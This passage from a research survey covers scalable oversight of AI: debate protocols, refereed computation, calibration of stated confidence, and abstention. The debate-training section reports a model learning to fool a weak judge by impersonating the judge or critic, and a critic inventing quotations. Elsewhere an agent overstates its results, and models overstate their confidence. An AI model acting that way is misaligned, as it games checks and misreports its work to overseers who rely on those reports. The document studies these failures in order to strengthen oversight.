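| 2 | 786,432 | no | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | yes | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | no | 65,536 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 19 | 699,998 | yes | 2 |
| 20 | 699,999 | yes | 1 |

Both systems now give $83,204,115 as the total after 699,999 payments. The list shows that the next payment was $240. One system gives the new total as $83,204,355, and the other gives $83,204,455. The judge adds $240 to $83,204,115 and finds that the second system is wrong.

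The dishonest system can't avoid being caught by changing its answers between questions. The honest system always reports the true total, so any total they agree on is true. The last step therefore starts from a true total, and the dishonest system has to get a single addition wrong. If both systems are dishonest, they can agree on a false total, and the judge may accept a wrong answer.

Ran Canetti and colleagues developed this method for ordinary programs, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to training neural networks. The referee repeats only one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. But computers that do the work correctly can still get different results, because different hardware adds rounded numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes the order the same on all hardware,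 but it also makes a small language model run around 60% slower.

The judge can skip the 20 questions if an opponent knows where the error is. In *cross-examination*, one system writes down the result of every step and the other points to a step it says is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that the judge has to read only 23 bits for a circuit of about a million logic gates. Twenty of those bits identify the disputed gate, and the other three are its two inputs and its output.

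### From computations to arguments

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using *debate* to supervise AI. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. They hoped that honest arguments would win more often, so the systems would learn to make them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that makes a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing through it. The opponent then disputes one line of the trace, which calls a shared software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number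 without understanding the rest of the program.

This works only if the claim breaks down into parts the judge can check. If the dispute had ended with "this design is more elegant", the judge would have had nothing to look up.

Debate also needs an opponent that can find the flaw and has an incentive to reveal it. Rewarding the opponent for winning provides the incentive, but two copies of the same system may miss the same flaws. KataGo failed to detect that its ring of stones was in danger, so a second copy probably wouldn't have alerted the judge.

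Finally, finding a flaw must not be much harder than hiding one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that the original proposal assumes lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may be false in any particular case.

### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can sometimes make an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the error. The AI researcher Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, using prime numbers as an example. Suppose a debater says 10,403 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 50 and none from 51 to 101. The opponent can easily find the factor 101 and win.

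Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two secret primes of similar size. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater again divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these statements is false but not which. The opponent would have to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row to reach the error by halving the range. The judge could run the quick test here, but most arguments have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

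One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For the program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. An honest debater can then win without solving an impossible problem, but has to do much more writing.

In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones. Her opponent, the estimator Bob, gives each a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the error. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and they repeat the process with that claim. Human judgement settles the last claim. Alice's rewards depend on how wrong Bob's probabilities are and on whether she correctly predicts the direction of the error.

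Suppose Alice makes ten claims, and both she and Bob know that exactly one is false but not which one. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that the argument as a whole fails. Alice will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same thing in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. She therefore gains very little by obfuscating.

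However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by slightly doubting many of their parts. Alice's argument therefore has to be *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is misleading is at most 4%. But if an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

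If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, even if they are correct, to avoid accepting incorrect ones. This works poorly for long mathematical proofs, in which almost every step is essential, but a proof checker can often verify those.

The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. UK AISI lists improving the bound as an open problem, along with finding a way to let debaters make counterarguments again. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers, who are now coauthors, found and fixed the mistake.

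### When the judge has to ask a person

Many claims, such as the claim that a contract clause is fair, depend on human judgement. Theorists represent the person as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose internal steps are hidden. A laboratory test or a database can also be an oracle. The best-known interactive proofs rewrite a whole computation as algebra, which is impossible if some of its steps happen in a person's head.

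Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that some computations can't be checked with much less work, whatever method the judge uses. These computations consult an oracle whose answers are random. A judge who questions a single prover must ask the oracle about as many questions as the computation itself asks, up to a constant factor. For example, suppose a conclusion depends on whether the number of "yes" answers among a million is odd. Changing one answer reverses the conclusion, and a judge who checks 1,000 answers at random has only a 0.1% chance of finding the change.

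*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes three ways around this limit, each of which needs an extra assumption.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) explains that if one of two provers is honest, the judge may need to ask the oracle only one question. Both provers report the oracle's answer to each question, and the judge accepts the answer if they agree. The first time they disagree, the judge asks the oracle, finds out which prover lied and trusts the other one from then on.

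Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if changing a small share of the oracle's answers never changes the result. If that share is 5%, a prover has to falsify more than 5% of the answers to establish a false result, and a judge who checks 90 answers at random has a 99% chance of catching at least one false one. This holds whether there are a thousand answers or a billion. The prover has to settle on its answers before learning which ones the judge will check, and much of the mathematics goes into ensuring this.

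Some important questions aren't robust. For example, a single ruinous clause can make a contract unacceptable, however good the other clauses are. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people about each clause and taking the majority view. This helps with careless mistakes, but not if everyone misunderstands the clause in the same way.

**Signed answers.** The oracle can digitally sign each answer so that the prover can't invent any. Chiesa and colleagues show that a judge can then quickly check any computation that uses the answers, even if the computation isn't robust. For example, a laboratory could sign its test results for a new drug, and the drug's developer could prove that the molecule passed without revealing its structure. The judge has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results. Signatures save time only for the judge, because the laboratory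 still has to run every test the computation needs.

### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) made the method for robust computations much more efficient by letting the judge rewind the prover, which is possible with a program but not with a person. The judge saves the prover's state, asks a question, then restores that state and asks a different question. Since the prover has no memory of the earlier question, it can't adjust its false answers to be consistent with each other. The judge can therefore treat the answers as if the prover had written them all down before the questioning began.

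The protocol needs neither an honest opponent nor cryptography. After a one-time preparation that takes about as long as the computation, the judge's work depends on the length of the input and output and on how robust the computation is, but hardly on the number of steps. The prover's work is roughly proportional to the size of the computation. A prover that can store information somewhere the judge doesn't rewind can break the guarantee, so the judge has to control the whole machine.

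Guan and colleagues tested this on computations that called a simple handwritten-digit classifier up to 67 million times. The judge typically called the classifier only about 76 times, with at most about a one in a trillion chance of accepting a wrong result, but it saved time only when the computation made more than about seven million calls. For the largest computation, checking took an eighth as long as doing the work directly. The test computations must also have been very robust. If the checks are random samples, 76 of them can give such a low error rate only when about 30% of the classifier's answers must be wrong to change the result.

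### Experiments with human and AI judges

The theorems assume that the judge never makes a mistake about a single step. Real judges make such mistakes, and debate has helped them less reliably. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people. Participants had to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement, in three turns each of up to 100 words.

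Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one randomly assigned statement and answered questions, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is some evidence for debate, but 57.6% is only slightly better than guessing. The percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the difference between the two final scores could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes after a debate, giving more weight to confident voters, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added almost nothing.

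AI judges had mixed results in the same experiment. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Discussion among AI judges could also favour wrong answers. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones.

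Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that predict when debate helps. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

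| Task | Stronger model (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

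The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain these results, since the pair with a gap of 13.2 points gained nothing and a pair with a gap of 8.5 points gained a lot. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticisms instead of just summarising them. This is only a plausible hypothesis, because it is based on five pairs. Where debate helped, it reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed false rejections. Further rebuttals after the first criticism made no measurable difference.

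### Training against a weak judge

A judge that works well at first can fail once a system trains against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. Holding that accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

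The critic also tried to fool the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited its word count. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the other side of misreading the question. Adding a rebuttal largely made up for the weaker judge. In a separate experiment, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, so an honest opponent may have the right answer and still lose.

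Developers can also train a system to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. In the *prover-verifier game* that Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues studied in 2024, a small model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model learns to write correct solutions that the small model accepts and, when told to be deceptive, incorrect ones that fool it. According to Reddy and Karmakar, the resulting solutions were also easier for people to check.

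This training can lower accuracy, a loss sometimes called the *legibility tax*, because a system may reach correct answers that it can't explain simply. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told their model to write solutions in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than without the instruction and then fell quickly, perhaps because the model focused on formatting instead of mathematics. In discovery, the loss could fall mostly on the best answers, since ideas that are new to the checker are likely to be the hardest to explain.

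### Which surprising conclusions a judge can reach

Debate can establish a surprising conclusion if the judge can check the disputed part without judging the whole. Someone who is convinced that a company's accounts are correct will still accept that $83,204,115 plus $240 is not $83,204,455. Similarly, two Go programs that evaluated AlphaGo's move 37 differently could play on from that position, and an amateur could count the territory at the end without understanding the move. One game wouldn't prove that the move was the best available, but the program that rated it a blunder could try to exploit it.

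With judges as fallible as those in the experiments, though, a debate can't make a very unlikely claim credible. Suppose a panel accepts 65.3% of true claims and 34.7% of false ones, in line with the best result Carro and colleagues got with people. The panel's acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.9, so a 1% chance of being true rises to just 1.9%.

Some conclusions can't be broken down into parts that the judge can check. An 11th-century debate about an air conditioner would soon have reached physics that nobody in the audience knew. Judging whether a drug is safe over thirty years requires observations that nobody has made yet, and arguing can't replace them. Debate is also unreliable on questions where human judgement is systematically wrong, because both sides learn to say what the judge will believe.

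A system's intuition may be the hardest thing for a weaker judge to check. After training on millions of compounds, a model might correctly predict that a new one is toxic without an argument for it. If a debate forces the model to give reasons, it may make them up, and an opponent could refute them all even though the prediction is right. The judge would do better to ignore the reasons and test the compound on cells.

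## Calibration: how far stated confidence can be trusted

A system can give a probability that its answer is right even if it can't explain the answer. Suppose a model gives a new compound a 90% chance of being toxic, and nine in ten of its past predictions at that level were correct. A validator might then accept the prediction without testing the compound.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated system states 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values.

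The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, depends on both. Lower is better, and always stating 50% gives 0.25. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures only calibration. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence and finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence in band − share right in band|

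*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means discrimination no better than chance, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

A system can have calibration or discrimination without the other. Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions and get 50 right:

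| System | Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for every answer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% for each right answer, 85% for each wrong one | 0.36 | 0.45 | 1 |
| C | 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 10% for the rest (5 right) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.9 |

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration alone is a poor standard, using the example of a perfectly calibrated system whose scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A second system could separate right from wrong answers perfectly and still have a worse Brier score than the first. Some real models resemble the second system. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.331.

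Discrimination is enough for deciding which answers to check first, but a validator who wants to accept an answer without checking it needs calibrated confidence to know how likely the answer is to be right.

### One hundred open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, compared a model's confidence with its results on open problems. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using differential equations. The model had to choose ones it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two sessions. Half were supposed to be obscure, and half fairly well known in the field. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success, then spent almost three weeks working on them.

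Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight conjectures that already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts, three that weren't clear true-or-false questions, and two that the model answered only because the wording left out a condition. On the remaining 87, the average forecast was 0.617, so a well-calibrated model would have solved about 54, but this one solved nine, or 10.3%.

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. Always stating 10% would have scored about 0.09. But the AUROC was 0.714, because problems with higher forecasts were more likely to end in a solution:

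| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it had scored at 0.75 or above (23.5%), and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only a few problems would therefore have done about three times as well by choosing from the high-scoring ones as from the rest.

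Many of the failures came from mistaking a plausible first step for a proof. For example, the model gave an 85% chance to a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the conjecture to two simpler conditions but didn't prove that they hold.

Nine successes are too few to establish how good the ranking was, especially since five of them came from two arguments that each solved several related problems. An analysis that allowed for related problems, using a slightly larger set of 92 problems, gave a 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance (0.5). The model may also have put more effort into the problems it rated most promising, which would make its ranking look better than it was.

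The model chose the problems and kept only those it scored at 50% or more, so the study can't show how accurate the model's lower forecasts would be. This selection probably also exaggerated the model's overconfidence, because the problems that a model rates highest will include many that it overrates.

The main limitation for a validator is that the model forecast whether it would solve each problem, not whether a finished answer was true. When it failed on a problem it had given itself an 85% chance of solving, the failure wasted some computing time but didn't produce a false theorem. Khaitan and colleagues didn't need to rely on the model's confidence for the problems it solved, because they had machine-checked proofs, though some of these assumed known geometric facts.

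### Confidence in finished answers

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. The questions tested spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and the exact wording of well-known books. Some were impossible to work out, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

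| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser, even though all of them got more than half of the questions right. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was less accurate than the best models but better calibrated. Because this was only one person, the comparison is weak evidence about people in general.

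The best models did well here, but multiple-choice questions are unlike most research. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents. The models had to find several facts in different files and combine them. When the collection included many irrelevant files, the models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers and below 50% in only 9%.

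The 72% is probably too high, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for using a different format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional rescoring lowered it to about 50%. A validator also needs to know how often a confident answer is wrong, which this figure doesn't measure. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for 118 answers, averaging 98.4%, and the original grader marked 81.4% of them right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% for 81 answers, averaging 93.5%, and 88.9% were right. Fable 5 also gave some useful warnings, since only one of the six answers it scored below 60% was right, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored no answers below 60%.

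A model can be well calibrated on one kind of question about scientific advances and badly calibrated on another. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions based on 4,760 real advances. When GPT-5.4 chose which of several technical approaches would make an advance possible, it was right 79.2% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.033. When it predicted whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49.1% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. All six models were overconfident on this second task, with ECEs from 0.16 to 0.31.

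One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug could strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly because the finding would be so novel and specific, but researchers did show it by then. The model's reasoning was sensible, but like forecasts based on how difficult a task looks, it misses the rare successes.

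AI agents that carry out research also tend to be overconfident. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent trying to improve a training method reported that its work was "in strong state" before comparing it with the existing method. Its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested whether an agent could predict how much the conclusion of a data analysis would change if someone repeated the analysis with slightly different, equally reasonable choices. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual changes.

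### Where newer models have improved

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* that calibration improved greatly within about four weeks. They asked models whether each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or AI-generated. Most of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 were overconfident, with average confidence exceeding accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. Among five models released in July, the difference ranged from −5.7 to +3.3 points, and it was only 0.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best Brier score improved from 0.098 to 0.070.

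Discrimination between right and wrong answers also improved. Most of the June models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, but three of the July models were 8 to 12 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

On ConfidenceBench, Anthropic's Opus models improved from a Brier score of 0.191 for version 4.1 to 0.149 for 4.5 and 0.103 for 4.6. Some of this improvement came from higher accuracy. Expected calibration error rose from 0.124 for version 4.1 to 0.141 for 4.5, then fell to 0.069 for 4.6. Newer models aren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of all 15 models, well behind the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

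More recent models can be underconfident. GPT-6 Luna's stated probabilities were slightly too low on a set of medical exam questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049 in Spanish and 0.062 in English.

### Recalibration

If a system is consistently overconfident, people can use its past results to correct its scores, which is called *recalibration*. For example, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved three of the eight conjectures to which it gave a forecast of 80% to 89%, so a mathematician could treat such a forecast as 37.5%. But with only eight problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

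Recalibration can't make a system better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Codex agents review finished software changes. The agents gave the changes an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. A standard statistical correction reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC was only 0.58, and a correction that preserves the order of the scores can't raise it. The corrected scores must therefore mostly lie close to 35%, which is accurate on average but does little to help a validator choose which changes to accept. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) also warns that some methods achieve an ECE near zero by making all the scores almost the same.

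Better discrimination requires new information about each answer. Kaddour and colleagues tried telling the reviewing agents to look for bugs instead of asking whether the change was correct. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a change an 85% chance of success because it looked like similar code elsewhere. A reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would drop the new data, and gave the change a 25% chance. The change failed. Across all cases, the instruction to look for bugs raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 but slightly lowered it for GPT-5.2 Codex, and either difference could be due to chance.

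It may also help to hide from the model who wrote the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For some wrong answers, their confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as their own.

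### Accepting an answer on confidence alone

The argument for accepting an unchecked output relies on the system's past calibration. Past outputs with a stated confidence of 95% were correct 95% of the time. This output also has a stated confidence of 95%, and a 5% chance of error is acceptable, so the validator can accept it.

If the system is calibrated for the kind of claim it is making, a validator can trust its stated confidence even when the claim is very surprising. When a claim passes a check, the validator still has to consider the base rate to work out how likely the claim is to be true, but a calibrated probability already takes the base rate into account. Suppose the system gives a claim a 95% probability and experts had given it one chance in a thousand. Unless the experts know something the system doesn't, their surprise is no reason to lower the 95%.

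The argument assumes that somebody measured the system's calibration on similar questions, that the calibration holds for this kind of claim, and that the system has no incentive to overstate its confidence.

#### Similar questions

Good calibration on one task often doesn't carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy on portraits, but its most confident answers about financial documents were overconfident by about 17 points on average, at least under the original grading. GPT-6 Luna's expected calibration error (ECE) was about twice as high on a second rheumatology benchmark as on the exam questions.

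*CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method that improved calibration on some question sets not used in training, though errors remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee for its method, but notes that the guarantee no longer applies if new questions differ from those used for calibration.

Discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones, can also fail. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, when biomedical questions became much harder. Recalibration can't help at that point because the scores no longer indicate which answers are right.

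Novelty makes calibration hard to measure because measuring it requires knowing the answers. If nobody has answered a question before, the validator has to rely on the system's calibration on solved questions, which are often easier and may have appeared in its training data. The alternative is to wait until people have settled enough of the system's new claims, which could take years in medicine.

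#### The kind of claim

A system can be calibrated on average but not for surprising claims, just as a Go program can have a low error rate overall but a high one on strange moves. Matta and colleagues note more generally that good calibration on a set of questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on any particular part of it.

On unusual tasks, models can even be more confident when they are wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could infer a writer's age from a passage. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. Sending the least confident answers to a human reviewer would have caught errors no better than choosing answers at random for some models, and worse for others.

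A separate record of surprising claims would help, but estimating a success rate of around 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 such claims that have been confirmed or refuted. Few systems have that many, and the record starts again when a new model replaces the old one.

Validators can run some tests of confidence without knowing the correct answers. If a system must answer one question correctly to answer another, it shouldn't be more confident about the later question than the earlier one. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on two-step questions, measuring its confidence by how often 16 attempts gave the same answer. Giving the model the answer to the first step should have raised its confidence, but its confidence fell in 31% of cases. A failure on this test shows that the scores can't all be sound probabilities, but a pass proves little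 because a system that always states 100% will pass.

#### Incentives to overstate

Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't teach a model to state its confidence accurately, because the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several kinds of reward on small models and found that rewarding only correct answers led to the most overconfidence. Rewarding a model whenever someone accepts its answer could be worse, because overstating its confidence would then increase its reward.

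*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes a reward that fixes this incentive:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average penalty from the second term is 0.24 if the stated confidence is 60% and 0.33 if it is 90%, so reporting confidence honestly is penalized less.

A model scores best on average by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. If that answer has probability p of being right, the average score is p − p(1 − p) = p². A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence avoids the penalty but scores zero.

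Rewarding a model for calibrated confidence only works on questions that somebody can grade. A model trained this way might also be honest about its confidence on other questions, but the reward doesn't directly encourage it. If the model can tell which questions people are able to grade, it could earn an excellent record on those and still overstate its confidence on the rest.

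## Abstention and provisional acceptance

Instead of giving a doubtful answer with low confidence, a system can decline to answer, which researchers call *abstention*. Whether it should depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is at least 0 and less than 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

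p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above 0 only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2, so the system should give the first and withhold the second. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 9, when it is above 90%.

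### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most AI benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is the same rule with t = 0, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this leads them to select models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

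*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Their scores imply that this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the method, even though it raises the average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer subtracts a point. The other three models showed the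 same pattern.

Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend *open rubrics*, which state the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. Just stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they gave a single answer, which is worse than declining every question. Even with the penalty stated, they answered too often because they overestimated their chances of being right.

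*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two possible causes of confident errors besides grading. One is that people who rate answers during post-training tend to prefer ones that agree with them, which can reward a falsehood even if no benchmark does. The other is a limit proved in 2024, that no language model can match the correct answers on every possible input. The proof counts any mismatch as a hallucination, usually including "I don't know", so it limits how often a model can be right but doesn't establish how often it must assert something false.

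Some newer benchmarks penalise errors. One gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and ConfidenceBench scores the model's stated probabilities. But in April 2026 Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks still rewarded guessing. They also accept that users rarely state a penalty for errors, so a model that does well with an open rubric may still guess in ordinary use.

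### Error against coverage

A system that can decline has two important results: its *coverage*, which is the share of questions it answers, and the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the error rate. Plotting one against the other gives a curve that shows how many answers users lose for each reduction in errors. Suppose a calibrated system has answers to 100 questions, 40 with 95% confidence, 30 with 80% and 30 with 40%:

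| Threshold | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74 | 26 | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 62 | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% |

The 50% threshold avoids 18 errors and loses 12 right answers. Raising it to 90% avoids only 6 more errors but loses another 24 right answers. This tradeoff depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, declining 60 questions would leave the error rate at about 26%.

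### Teaching models to decline

Researchers have tried several ways of getting models to decline more often. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used reinforcement learning that rewarded "I don't know". Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, changed only the prompt. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, left a model's answers alone and trained a second copy of it to decide which ones to show. The table compares these with the consistency check on Gemini 3 Pro:

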